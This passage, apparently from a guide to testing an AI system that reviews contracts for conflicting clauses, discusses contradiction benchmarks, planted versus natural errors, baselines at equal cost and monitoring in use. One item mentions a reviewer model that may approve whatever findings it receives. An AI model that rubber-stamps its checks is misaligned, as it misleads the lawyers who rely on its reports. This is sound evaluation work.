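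These intervals also assume that items are independent. The system can miss several conflicts planted in one contract for the same reason, for example because an agent never opens a certain schedule, so 50 conflicts spread over 25 contracts give a more precise estimate than 50 conflicts in five contracts.

Very small tests are common. Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) tested *ContraVis*, a tool that links related paragraphs, by planting five contradictions in each of four contracts. The tool found 15 of the 20, and the same model without the links found 8. The confidence intervals for these detection rates are 53% to 89% and 22% to 61%, so the links probably helped, but the test is too small to show by how much. Sante and colleagues describe the comparison as deliberately small and not a benchmark.

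### Two benchmarks of contradictory legal documents

CLAUSE is the largest set of altered contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make about 24,000 alterations in more than 7,500 contract files. The alterations cover five types of flaw (ambiguity, omission, misused terms, structural flaws and direct inconsistency). Each type has two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, which makes ten kinds in all.

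A second model call discarded weak alterations. Three language-technology researchers then checked a sample of the rest and accepted 98.58% of it. The paper describes the sample inconsistently, as 25% of the data and as 13,275 alterations, which would be more than half.

Four models classified each contract by whether it contained any discrepancy. The table covers direct inconsistencies within commercial contracts from one of the two source collections. The paper does not report the false-alarm rates, which are calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall.

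| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 83% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 74% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 53.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 90% of the altered contracts only because it flagged nearly every contract. About half of the contracts were altered, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 score of about 67, higher than the score of any of the four models. The unaltered contracts may contain real flaws, in which case some of the flags counted as false alarms would be correct. Even so, only Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged altered contracts more often than unaltered ones.

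*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) is much smaller but closer to comparing agents' findings, because many of its contradictions lie between two documents. It consists of 50 generated documents for an invented aerospace company, with six kinds of planted contradictions: times, numbers, who has authority, procedures, reversed policies and scope. For example, one statement applies a rule worldwide and another only to Asia and the Pacific. Human readers noticed only 43% of the contradictions.

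Mantravadi and colleagues tested a small model trained to recognise contradictions, GPT-4o as a judge, and a combination of the two. When the two disagree, the combination in effect follows whichever is more confident.

| Detector | Within one document: precision / share caught | Between documents: precision / share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 37% / 82% | 16% / 67% |
| GPT-4o | 74% / 76% | 32% / 88% |
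| Combination | 90% / 90% | 66% / 76% |

The test pairs were those that at least one detector had flagged, plus the planted ones. The published rates imply that 38 of the 100 pairs within documents and 51 of the 306 pairs between documents were real contradictions. Contradictions make up a far smaller share of the pairs in real contracts, so precision would be lower there.

Neither paper tests a model from 2026. As Sami and colleagues' method reached F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 with newer models on the local government and university policies and a set of confidentiality agreements. Mahmud's hardware test includes several current models. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty modules and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none but rejected 13.2% of the correct ones. If only 1% of modules were faulty, about 35% of the modules Haiku flagged would actually be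 faulty, compared with 7% of those Gemini flagged. The builder has to measure both error rates again for contract clauses.

### What planted conflicts leave out

A planted conflict is usually easier to find than a natural one. Mahmud compared real bugs, written by code-generating models, with simple planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of database queries, checks by a model judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the system's overall score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced. The 70% to 90% figure also overstates how well the checks worked, because the system held back a third or more of the correct answers too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which audited 50 model-written contradictions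 in scientific papers, likewise cautions that they may not resemble genuine errors.

The literature relies heavily on synthetic cases. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the cases were synthetic. A law firm can add natural cases from its own files, such as contracts that the parties later amended because two clauses clashed. These will be few, and they cover only conflicts that somebody noticed, so their results are best reported separately from those for planted conflicts.

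The mix of error types also differs between planted and real errors. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents. Reasoning errors, which include contradictory clauses, made up 26.8% of the planted errors but only 17.8% of the errors in a sample of 50 real documents. An overall score depends on this mix, so the builder should report results for each kind of conflict separately.

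Omissions are harder to test because no passage contains the error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from medical notes and asked model judges to rate the damaged and complete versions. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance) when a note contained something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Changing the wording or taking votes did not help much.

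Listing the facts from the consultation and checking whether each one was in the note did help, but the best version still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. For a contract, the equivalent is a list of required subjects. If the supply contract had no clause on disputed invoices, no two findings would conflict over it, but a check for that subject could reveal the gap. CLAUSE does include omissions, but a test made only of contradictions can't measure how well a system finds them.

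Questions of judgement have no single correct answer that the test can plant. The test can still include clauses that raise these questions, such as one that lets the schedules prevail "on prices". It should score whether the system sent the question and the relevant text to a person, not which reading the system chose.

### Baselines at equal cost

A good score doesn't show that the design produced it, since many agents and rechecks use a lot of computation and a simpler system might do as well with the same amount. A fair test compares the full system with four others:

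| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| One agent reads the whole file once, with the same token budget if it can use it | The division among agents is unnecessary |
| One agent runs several times, and the system merges the flags | The benefit comes from extra attempts |
| Several agents answer the same questions and vote | The benefit comes from collecting more opinions |
| The same reviewer rechecks the same number of randomly chosen findings | Any second look helps, whether or not agents disagreed |

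The most important comparison for this system is with rechecking findings chosen at random. If rechecking 100 disputed findings corrects 30 errors and rechecking 100 random ones corrects 28, finding the conflicts has added little. If the random recheck corrects only 5, disagreement is a useful guide to which findings to recheck.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, show why a single agent deserves a fair chance. They gave one agent and several multi-agent designs the same number of tokens for reasoning, on questions that require several facts. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. They also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass on from C. Then

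I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Messages made from a file can't tell a reader more about the answer than the file does, so an agent that used the whole file perfectly would do at least as well as a team. Real agents use long files imperfectly, so a team might still win on a long contract, and only a test can settle it.

Two systems with the same token budget may not use the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini 2.5 agent appeared to stop reasoning well before its limit, while a team with the same limit produced more reasoning. The tester should therefore count the tokens used and any time people spend. Dividing the total cost by the number of confirmed conflicts gives a figure that is easy to compare. Xie and colleagues, for example, spent $11.12 per valid report with VeriSpec.

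Repeated runs also vary in strength as a baseline. Keeping every flag from three runs worked well on Liu's memos. In Mahmud's test, however, a majority vote over five runs did not improve accuracy, because the model gave the same answer all five times for more than 93% of the modules. The builder should tune every system on one set of contracts and compare the systems on another. Otherwise, the most heavily tuned system has an advantage.

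### Signs of trouble in use

Once the system is running, some problems show up in its own records:

- Agents disagree less, but accuracy does not improve. Suppose conflicts fall from 40 to 12 per contract after a change to the prompts, while the random checks still find errors in 8% of agreed findings. The agents have probably become more alike, and the system has fewer conflicts to act on. The builder should undo the change or move more checks to agreed findings.
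- Rechecks nearly always reverse the finding. Reversals are normal when one of two findings has to be wrong, so the rate to watch is the one in the random sample, where most findings should be right. If that rate is high, the builder can slip findings that a lawyer has already confirmed into the queue. If the reviewer reverses those too, the request is probably leading it to find fault.
- Rechecks almost never reverse a finding. The reviewer may be approving whatever it receives. A few findings with known errors will show whether it is.
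- Closed conflicts reappear. An old finding may have returned from a summary that nobody recomputed, or two reviewers may be undoing each other's corrections. Giving each conflict a permanent number makes it possible to count how often it reopens and to see which step reopened it.
- Lawyers dismiss more flags, or dismiss them faster. Precision may have fallen because the new contracts contain fewer conflicts. The lawyers may also have stopped reading the flags, which the builder can test by including a planted conflict in a practice file.

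The builder should keep some planted contracts in reserve and run them again whenever the model, the prompts or the type of contract changes. A provider can change a model without changing its name, so it is sensible to run them every month or so even when nothing seems different.
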